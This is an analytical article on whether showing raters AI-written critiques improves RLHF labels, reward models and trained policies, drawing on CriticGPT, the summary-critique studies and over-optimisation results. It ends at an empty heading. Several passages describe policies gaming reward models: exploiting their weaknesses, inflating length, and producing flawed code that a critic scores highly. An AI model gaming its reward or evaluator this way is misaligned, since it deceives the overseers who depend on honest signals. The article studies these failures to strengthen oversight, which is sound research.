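# Whether critique-assisted human labels produce better reward models and policies

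## The claim and the three steps it depends on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can tell a better answer from a worse one but nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Raters are the people who compare or score outputs to produce training labels. They overlook flaws, and a model trained on their labels can learn to give answers that look right but contain mistakes. One proposed remedy is to show raters a critique, a written comment that points out a supposed flaw in an output, before they decide. A language model that writes critiques is called a critic. Supporters expect critiques to improve the labels, and better labels to produce models with fewer hidden errors.

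### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the familiar form of the procedure, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. The researchers hired 40 raters, who wrote example answers and then ranked the model's outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. They then trained the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher, using 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

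The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write it as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the output the rater preferred, and $y_l$ is the other output. $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $P$ is the probability of that preference. The reward model supplies $r(x,y)$, the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$. The constant $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An output that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points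 higher has a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the reward model by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs. The rater's judgment affects this expression only by determining which output is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. If the rater picked the flawed output, training raises that output's score.

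Policy training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs over many prompts. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is a precaution, because a policy that drifts far from its starting point can produce outputs that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

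Best-of-n uses the same reward model with less compute and leaves the policy unchanged. The system samples $n$ outputs from the policy for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Other methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, update the policy directly from the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model.

Raters' mistakes can affect policies whose developers never dealt with those raters, because reward models can be reused. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe published in September, still includes a stage of reinforcement learning against a reward model, but it collected no new human labels for that stage. Instead, it used an existing reward model from the family that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced.

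### How a critique could change a label

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper that presented OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, includes an example in which ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses anything outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function converts the path to its full form and uses `startswith` to check whether it begins with `/safedir`. The code reads well and passes the obvious tests, opening `/safedir/notes.txt` and refusing `/etc/passwd`. But it also opens `/safedir-private/keys.txt`, because that path begins with the same characters. CriticGPT's critique identified this flaw and a second one involving symbolic links (files that point to another location). It recommended using `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust check instead.

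Suppose a rater has to choose between this answer and a longer, clumsier, but secure one that compares whole directory names. Without help, the rater may well choose the tidy, insecure program. With the critique on screen, the rater can expose the flaw by testing a single path, and chooses the secure program instead. This swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the fit now raises the secure program's score. The flaw is a subtle error, meaning a real flaw that an unassisted rater usually misses in the time allowed.

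The same critique could also mislead a rater. `commonpath` compares the text of two paths and does not follow symbolic links, so the recommended function fixes the first vulnerability but not the second. A rater who learned to treat `commonpath` as a sign of a secure program would repeatedly approve programs with the remaining flaw. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics also report bugs that don't exist, which can lead a rater to change a correct choice to a wrong one.

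### Where the idea came from

Two 2018 proposals used AI to help evaluate AI. One, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), addressed the problem that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect. One could train a system both to answer and to point out flaws in answers. Because those criticisms may also be wrong, a second system should be able to challenge them, which leads to a debate between two systems with a human judge. In the paper's example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first argues that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The method depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To save human time, Irving et al. expected a trained reward predictor to replace the judge in most debates.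 Their one experiment measured judging accuracy, with a small image classifier in place of a human judge. With six pixels of an image revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling. A first agent learns from ordinary human feedback. It then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. To train an agent that writes novels, for instance, a user would rely on assistants that summarise the plot and track the characters. The scheme assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The paper left open whether one agent's mistakes would grow into larger ones in the next, an early form of the doubt about critiques.

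Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, reduced these schemes to a single round of written criticism. They reasoned that verifying a bug is easier than finding one, so a rater can use a critique they could not have written.

### What counts as an assisted label

An assisted label is a comparison or rating made by a human rater who has seen AI help, such as a critique, before deciding. The reward model is then trained on only the prompt, the outputs and the label, without the critique. Several other methods are similar enough that people often cite their results as evidence for this one.

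In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and an AI evaluator then picks the better of two answers. No person considers the critiques, so success with this method is evidence about AI judges and doesn't show how critiques affect human judges.

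Other researchers give critiques to the reward model itself. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a language model writes a critique of each output, and the researchers append it to that output in both training and testing. The preference labels don't change. Any gain comes from the extra text the reward model has when it scores an output, which an ordinary reward model trained on assisted labels lacks. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, covers another variant, generative reward models that write their own critiques and include verdicts such as "3 out of 5" in them.

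Developers can train a policy without raters or critiques when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, by rewarding the policy for passing the check. But an automatic test catches the flaw in the `/safedir` function only if somebody thought to include a path like `/safedir-private`.

### The three steps

The claim that critiques lead to better models joins three separate claims:

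1. Critiques make raters' labels more accurate.
2. More accurate labels make a reward model that ranks unseen outputs better.
3. That reward model trains a policy that makes fewer subtle errors.

To test whether critiques make labels more accurate, researchers need to have raters judge the same pairs with and without critiques, then compare the labels with a correct answer that the raters cannot see. That answer can come from a bug planted in advance or a slow review by experts, but the test only works if a correct answer exists. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one way of reading raters' judgments, as evidence about something that doesn't depend on the rater's say-so. "This program can leak files" fits that reading, but "This reply has a pleasant tone" fits it poorly, so a critique that changes a rater's mind about tone may change the label without making it more accurate.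 Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues both relied mainly on measures similar to counting the flaws that people find. Such counts don't quite measure label accuracy, because a flaw that the rater notices in both outputs, or one too minor to change their order, doesn't change the label.

Even if the labels improve, the reward model still has to learn the right lesson from them, and a label records which output is better but not why. The corrected `/safedir` pair is compatible with "prefer programs that cannot be tricked", but also with "prefer longer programs" and "prefer programs that avoid `startswith`". *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry reward models tend to learn the shallower rules, so if most winning outputs in the data are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness everywhere. The corrected labels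 may also be too few to have much effect. If one pair in fifty depends on a subtle error and critiques correct half of those labels, only one label in a hundred changes.

The evidence needed here is a comparison of two reward models that differ only in how raters produced the labels, tested on outputs that neither was trained on. *Skywork-Reward-V2* contains a test with roughly this design, in which raters either saw only the pair of outputs or could also use search engines and language models. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly. For most prompts in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), the reward model must pick the one good output among four, so guessing scores 25%. Some of the benchmark's factual items come from models instructed to insert subtle errors, which makes them more relevant here than items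 about style. The answer key should not come from raters who used the same critic, because any bias they took from it would then count as correct.

A higher score on such a test does not establish how well the reward model will work in policy training, because the test uses a fixed set of outputs, whereas the policy produces new ones and moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail, because optimisation concentrates on outputs whose score exceeds their true quality. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher scores from it while its actual game score collapsed. Over-optimisation means pushing a policy so hard toward the reward model's score that true quality stops rising or falls. It can also happen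 with best-of-n, since a larger $n$ gives more chances of drawing an output that the reward model overrates.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly. For example, a reward model might score the secure program 0.501 and the insecure one 0.500, with wide gaps only for outputs that the policy hardly ever produces. It would rank every pair correctly but give the policy almost nothing to learn from. In their theorem, the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the scores across the initial policy's own outputs, so a thousandfold drop in $V$ multiplies this lower bound by ten. The result concerns training speed and provides little information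 about where a long enough run would end up. It also implies that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

In synthetic tests reported in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy tracked best-of-n results well. High accuracy was less sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning, where performance could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different base models. A best-of-n gain is therefore useful evidence, but it cannot replace testing a trained policy.

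Comparing policies trained on assisted labels with policies trained on unassisted labels, using a standard independent of both, would test the whole claim at once. McAleese and colleagues called this kind of comparison the ideal evaluation of critiques but found it too expensive, as nearly everyone has. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They noted that this assumption might fail because critics may remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones. The final standard needs to be independent for the same reason. If the critic that helped the raters also grades the finished policies, a policy that has learned to write code the critic rates highly will pass, even if the code is flawed.

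## What theory predicts when labels become more accurate

The value of a critique depends mostly on whether it removes raters' random errors or their systematic ones. Random errors, such as clicking the wrong button, can go in either direction and cancel out as data grows. Systematic errors go in the same direction on a class of outputs, as when raters keep choosing the tidy, insecure program in the `/safedir` example, so more data does not remove them.

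### Random error

Take two outputs, A and B, and let $p$ be the probability that a rater with unlimited time would prefer A. In practice, each rater slips with probability $e$ and records the opposite choice, and the slips have nothing to do with what the outputs contain. A label favours A if the rater's considered choice was A and they recorded it correctly, or if it was B and they slipped:

$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

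Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the slips do to the margin:

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, both margins have the same sign, so the outputs keep the same order. If labelers slip 30% of the time, a 90% preference for A shrinks to 66%, but a reward model trained on enough labels will still score A higher.

Slips increase the amount of data needed. When preferences are fairly even, the average of $n$ labels typically differs from $p'$ by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Slips multiply the margin by $1-2e$, so the number of labels must grow in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$ to keep the margin equally large relative to this noise.

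Suppose assistance raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. Then $e$ falls from 0.3 to 0.2, $1-2e$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and $(0.6/0.4)^2 = 2.25$, so 10,000 assisted labels are about as useful as 22,500 unassisted ones. If an assisted label costs more than 2.25 times as much as an unassisted one, the developer would do better buying unassisted labels. This limit matters in practice because raters need time to read and check critiques. If a rater needs 10 minutes per label alone, the advantage disappears when labeling with a critique takes 22.5 minutes, even if the critic costs nothing to run.

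The factor of 2.25 is approximate. If one output is clearly better, labels also vary less as accuracy rises, and the same calculation gives a factor of almost 3. Majority voting gives a similar answer. Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time, and five do so 84% of the time. The factor also depends on the starting accuracy. Raising accuracy from 55% to 60% is worth having four times as many labels, but raising it from 90% to 95% is worth having only 1.27 times as many.

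Random slips preserve the order of the scores but distort the distances between them. If the reward model fits each pair exactly, a 30% slip rate shrinks a true gap of three points to 0.76 and a gap of one point to 0.37, so the larger gap becomes only about twice the smaller one. Best-of-n is unaffected because it uses only the order, but policy training also depends on the distances.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much policies improve with more labels. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In place of human raters, they used a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. For each small reward model, they ran best-of-n with $n$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true reward it reached. This peak was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$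 is the number of comparisons, so the gains from additional labels shrink quickly. On that curve, using 2.25 times as many labels, 67,500 instead of 30,000, brings only about 12% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with noisy labels, drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The same curve still fitted well. The reversals fell mostly on pairs with similar scores, whereas the simple derivation assumes that every pair is equally likely to be reversed. The team also selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model rather than training a policy. Even so, the result suggests that if critiques removed only random error, they would save some money on labels and improve the policy modestly.

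### Systematic error

Suppose that raters who compare a flawed output with a sound one choose the flawed output 60% of the time, perhaps because the flaw tends to come with confident, fluent writing. With 11 labels on such pairs, the majority favours the flawed outputs with a probability of 75%, and with 101 labels the probability is 98%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the flawed output scores $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points higher than the sound one, and more data only makes the estimate of this gap more precise.

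Assistance that lowers the figure to 55% halves the bonus to 0.20, but training still rewards the flaw. At 45%, the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.20, and training starts to discourage the flaw.

The effect on a policy follows from the training objective in the previous section. The policy that maximises it exactly gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\tau}$, where $e$ is again the base of natural logarithms. Suppose that 10% of the starting policy's outputs have the flaw, that flawed and sound outputs otherwise score the same, and that $\tau$ is 0.1.

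| Raters choose the flawed output | Score difference due to the flaw | Flawed outputs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | +0.41 | 86% |
| 55% of the time | +0.20 | 45% |
| 45% of the time | −0.20 | 1.5% |

Partial help is useful here because it leaves 45% of outputs flawed after training instead of 86%. But only 10% of the policy's outputs were flawed before training, so training on the better labels still made it worse in this respect. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, almost all outputs would end up flawed in the 55% case too.

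A critic has to find the flaw and convince the rater. Let $q$ be the chance that an unassisted rater prefers the flawed output, $d$ the chance that the critique identifies the flaw, and $a$ the chance that a rater who reads such a critique switches to the sound output. The chance that an assisted rater prefers the flawed output is then $q(1-da)$. For $q = 0.6$, most assisted raters prefer the sound output once $da$ exceeds about 17%, so a critic that finds the flaw half the time and convinces half the raters is good enough. The threshold rises with $q$, and for $q = 0.9$, $da$ must exceed about 44%.

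Average label accuracy can hide whether labelers' systematic preferences have changed direction. If only one pair in twenty involves the flaw, reducing how often labelers prefer the flawed response from 60% to 45% raises overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Researchers could easily dismiss that gain as negligible, even though training would now penalize the flaw instead of rewarding it. A ten-point gain in accuracy, on the other hand, might come entirely from fewer random mistakes, with labelers still choosing the wrong response more than half the time wherever they have a systematic bias.

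### How selection multiplies a small mistake

Best-of-n sampling can turn a reward model's mistake about a minority of outputs into a flaw in most of what users see. Suppose that 10% of a policy's outputs have a flaw and the reward model ranks every flawed output above every sound one. Best-of-16 then returns a sound output only if all 16 samples are sound, which happens with probability $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$, so it returns a flawed output about 81% of the time. With four samples the figure is 34%, and with 64 it is 99.9%. Even if only 1% of outputs have the flaw, best-of-16 returns a flawed output 15% of the time.

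The example is deliberately extreme. If a flaw added 0.41 points to a response's score, best-of-16 would favour it less strongly, because other features also raise scores.

Policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, raise the probability of outputs with above-average scores. An output has less influence on the update if the policy rarely produces it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that wrong scores have a negligible effect if they concern only outputs that the starting policy is very unlikely to produce. The maximum probability their bound allows for these outputs shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The theorem also assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. It gives little reassurance about a flaw that appears in 10% of outputs, because the policy would produce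 those outputs often.

Their analysis also suggests that critiques help most on common outputs that score above the policy's initial average because raters overlook a flaw. Outputs that score below that average generally lose probability anyway, so ranking two of them correctly hardly matters.

### A critic's own mistakes

Unassisted raters have different blind spots, so some of their errors cancel out across a large group. If all raters use the same critic, its mistakes can affect every label and are less likely to cancel out.

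Imagine pairs of equally good programs, one of which uses recursion (a function that calls itself). Unassisted raters choose the recursive program half the time. Now suppose a critic wrongly warns that 80% of the recursive programs will run out of memory, and half the raters who read the warning believe it and choose the other program. The remaining raters choose as before. The share of labels favouring recursion drops to

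$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.30$$

The reward model previously had no bias against recursion, but it now learns a penalty of 0.85 points, twice the size of the bonus in the 60% example. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic because critics do sometimes report bugs that don't exist.

A test of label accuracy would miss this bias against recursion. When two programs are equally good, neither label is wrong, and such pairs would not normally be in the test. If the critic also finds many real bugs, measured accuracy goes up while the policy learns to avoid recursion for no reason.

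Raters can also be misled when a critic reports no problem. If a critic reliably finds memory errors but never detects race conditions (bugs that depend on the timing of parallel operations), raters may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the code is safe and check it less carefully than they would alone. Policy training could make this worse by moving the policy towards programs with bugs the critic doesn't report.

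Asking people to judge the finished policy may not expose the problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers usually evaluate a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and having people rate the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so their failures are correlated.

### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

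Cleaner labels don't guarantee a better policy, because a reward model can acquire systematic errors that the labels never contained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic demonstration, and it introduced the gold-model design that Aouad and colleagues later followed. The gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained other reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised against them using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

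The proxy scores kept rising. The gold score, which counts as true quality in this experiment, rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised and the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes the loss that accumulates as optimisation continues. Both take different values for the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, true quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed its prediction at $n = 60{,}000$.

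Every label in this experiment was correct by the gold model's standard, so labelling errors cannot explain the fall. Independent noise in the proxy's scores cannot explain it either. Suppose that the proxy score equals true quality $X$ plus unrelated noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each additional point of proxy score then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

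points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. Progress is slower than the proxy score suggests, but it never reverses.

Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs that lie outside the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy learns that longer is always better, and the policy eventually writes answers far longer than anyone wants. The simple derivation assumes that a reward model that ranks labelled pairs correctly will also rank the policy's later outputs correctly, but this assumption fails because optimisation changes those outputs.

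In these experiments, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. But reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The rate at which extra labels make up for lower accuracy is therefore a poor guide to very small datasets, where even doubling the number of labels may achieve nothing. Larger proxy reward models were also more robust, so part of the problem is the reward model's capacity, which critiques do not change.

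Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out another source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people really want. They give the example of raters who choose an output that only appears to match their intent. Critiques address this mismatch, so the experiment does not measure how much they would help. It does show that considerable over-optimisation can remain even with perfect labels.

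### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Wen and colleagues came closest to testing the random-error derivation directly. They made ten versions of a training set, flipped a different share of the labels at random in each, and trained a reward model on each version. They used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 comparisons. For each comparison, they measured how much of the gain from optimising a policy against the gold model they could get by optimising it against the other model instead.

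The link between accuracy and policy quality that they called weak was a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 means that both measures rank the reward models identically. Greater accuracy usually helped, as the derivation predicts, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies. Under heavy best-of-n optimisation, true quality hardly fell when the gold standard was the unflipped model, but it fell for almost every proxy when the standard was a model trained with 15% of labels flipped. Flipping labels at random evidently did more than add independent noise to the scores. A finite dataset may contain clusters of mistakes by chance, and a neural network can generalise from them.

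Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy best predicted policy quality on pairs of a middling and a poor output for best-of-n, but on pairs of an excellent and a middling output for reinforcement learning. Subtle errors often separate excellent outputs from middling ones, so critiques might help reinforcement learning more than one would expect from average accuracy. This is an inference, since Wen and colleagues did not test critiques.

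To support their theorem about reward variance, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, again using a large reward model as the ground truth. One of the reward models was perfectly accurate, but the researchers had deliberately squeezed its scores close together. It improved true quality more slowly than less accurate models, which ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with a measure combining variance and accuracy.

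These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to make the point, so they don't mean that accuracy is usually harmful. In longer runs, the less accurate models reached their limit sooner, and true quality sometimes declined. Razin and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Their experiment contradicts the assumption that a reward model's ranking of responses is all that matters, but only for policy training.

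Some reward errors can even speed up training. Shang and colleagues consider a policy that often produces mediocre outputs and rarely produces excellent ones. With a completely correct reward, the policy can shift so much probability to the mediocre outputs that progress stalls for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring those outputs too low avoids the stall. A critique that persuades raters to correct an overly low score for a mediocre program could therefore make the label more accurate but slow training. When Shang and colleagues weighted ranking errors by their expected harm, the weighted measure usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

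Tests on published reward models give similar results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on *RewardBench*, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2* and for a time the standard accuracy benchmark, went with worse results after policy training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a positive relationship overall, with exceptions that depended on how easily a policy could exploit the reward model. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged ever longer answers, while its 72-billion-parameter model kept lengths much more stable and led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition. On coding benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%, so any effect of better labels on code might be similarly hard to detect there.

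*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two generative reward models, under the same conditions. The reward models had similar scores on three benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2*. One policy kept improving, while the other earned steadily higher rewards even as its average performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. The result may not apply to reward models that return only a number, but it shows that reward models with similar accuracy scores can produce very different policies.

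Benchmark answer keys can contain systematic errors. For the factual questions in *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues asked two language models to judge each answer, kept only the answers on which both agreed, and spot-checked examples. If both models miss the same subtle error, a false answer can enter the benchmark as a correct one. A reward model trained on better human labels would then score lower for correctly rating that answer as false. The simple derivation also assumes that each label has a fixed value, but that value depends partly on how well the reward model suits the policy.

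Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that update the policy directly from labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

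## Experiments on whether critiques improve human judgments

Most of the direct evidence on whether critiques help raters judge better comes from two OpenAI papers, published in 2022 and 2024. The models that wrote the critiques were far weaker than today's. Newer studies use stronger assistants, but on different tasks.

### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues studied summaries that answer a specific request about a text, such as describing a story's setting. They used examples from raters to fine-tune one language model to write and critique these summaries. In the main experiment, raters wrote as many different critiques of a summary as they could think of, with no time limit, and read only as much of the source text as they needed. The researchers chose long texts of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words) so that any benefit would be easier to see.

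Some raters worked alone, while others also saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model, sorted by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness. Assisted raters could copy a critique into their answer with one click and then edit it. Both groups reviewed summaries by the model, honest summaries by people, and summaries in which the same people had deliberately hidden a flaw. For each request, a different rater handled each of the six combinations of assistance and summary type.

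Raters with help found about 50% more flaws than raters working alone. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54%, and rated them 4.9 on average instead of 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Most of the additional critiques were minor, and most pointed out omissions, but raters with help also found more major and critical flaws, and more inaccuracies.

Critiques helped raters find more flaws in almost the same working time. In an earlier trial, raters found 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. The concern that assisted labels might cost too much to be worthwhile therefore doesn't apply to this task.

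Raters edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they used, which could mean that the critiques were good or that raters accepted them too easily. To check, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to describe the flaw they had hidden and then assess the other raters' critiques. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the difference is about two and a half times its own standard error. The summary writers considered 71% of the raters' critiques valid when raters had help and 73% when they did not.

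The share of critiques that were valid was similar with and without help, but raters made more invalid critiques with help. They made 0.96 valid critiques per summary with help and 0.62 without. Combined with the shares above, this implies about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.23 without. Some of the drop in ratings could therefore come from invalid critiques of summaries that were fine.

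The critic was trained on data from the same pool of raters it later helped. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make raters more careful. In an appendix, they suggest that raters' mistakes on this task may come mainly from occasional carelessness, which would be random error that more labels could also remove. Mistakes on the misleading summaries seem less random, because nearly three-quarters of unassisted raters missed the same hidden flaw. Those results are better evidence that critiques can correct systematic errors, although people wrote the flaws on purpose and a model's own errors may be easier or harder to spot.

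### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of code rather than summaries. They paid raters to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. Raters also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The raters then compared several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, with RLHF. Knowing the bug made the comparisons more reliable, since raters often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no bug description.

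"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tested CriticGPT on new bugs that people had inserted and on ChatGPT's own mistakes that a rater had already caught. Neither set is a good sample of the subtle errors that matter for training. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more serious than ordinary ones. The natural mistakes were included only because someone had noticed them without a critic. A natural mistake that unassisted raters usually miss would rarely appear in either set.

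The raters reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that raters wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

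For the assisted condition, the researchers pre-filled the rater's form with CriticGPT's critique. Raters often kept or deleted its comments, and less often edited them or added their own. Other raters then compared assisted and unassisted critiques of the natural mistakes without knowing which was which. They preferred the assisted critique 60.4% of the time, with a 69% confidence interval of 58.0% to 62.8%. That interval covers about one standard error on each side, so the result is about four standard errors above 50%, which is strong evidence that CriticGPT's help improved the critiques.

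But these raters were choosing between two critiques, not two programs, so their preference shows only that people wrote better reviews with help.

Critiques that people wrote with CriticGPT's help were more comprehensive than those people wrote without it, meaning they less often left out a clear and severe problem. They also contained more trivial complaints and hallucinated bugs (bugs that don't exist), though fewer than the critiques CriticGPT wrote alone. The same trade-off appeared across the critics, with longer critiques identifying more real bugs but also more false ones.

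McAleese and colleagues made the trade-off between finding bugs and raising false alarms adjustable. Their search method produced 28 candidate critiques for each program by repeatedly making the critic quote another piece of code and comment on it. It then chose the critique with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for each quoted piece. A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which find more bugs but also raise more false alarms.

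The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training labels. Counting missed bugs and false alarms isn't enough to decide, because false alarms do more harm when they follow a pattern, as in the recursion example.

### Second looks at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

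Selection alone could produce the whole fourfold difference, so the result doesn't establish that critiques make people four times as good at finding serious flaws. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and even a mediocre critic will flag flawed answers more often than sound ones. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers have a serious flaw that any second rater would notice. If the critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 16% of the sound ones, it flags 48 flawed and about 150 sound answers. Reviewers would then find serious flaws in 24% of the flagged answers even without seeing a critique. The critic would still be useful for choosing which answers to review again, but it would not have improved anyone's judgment.

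Suggestion could also raise the figure. Reviewers were shown a specific complaint, and some may have accepted a weak one that they would never have thought of themselves. The researchers had no independent answer key to separate these cases from real discoveries. Reviewers didn't believe every complaint, though, since they did not report a substantial problem in 76% of the flagged cases.

A fairer test would use only flagged answers, show the critique to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, and have experts who haven't seen the critique check the verdicts.

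### Choosing the better output

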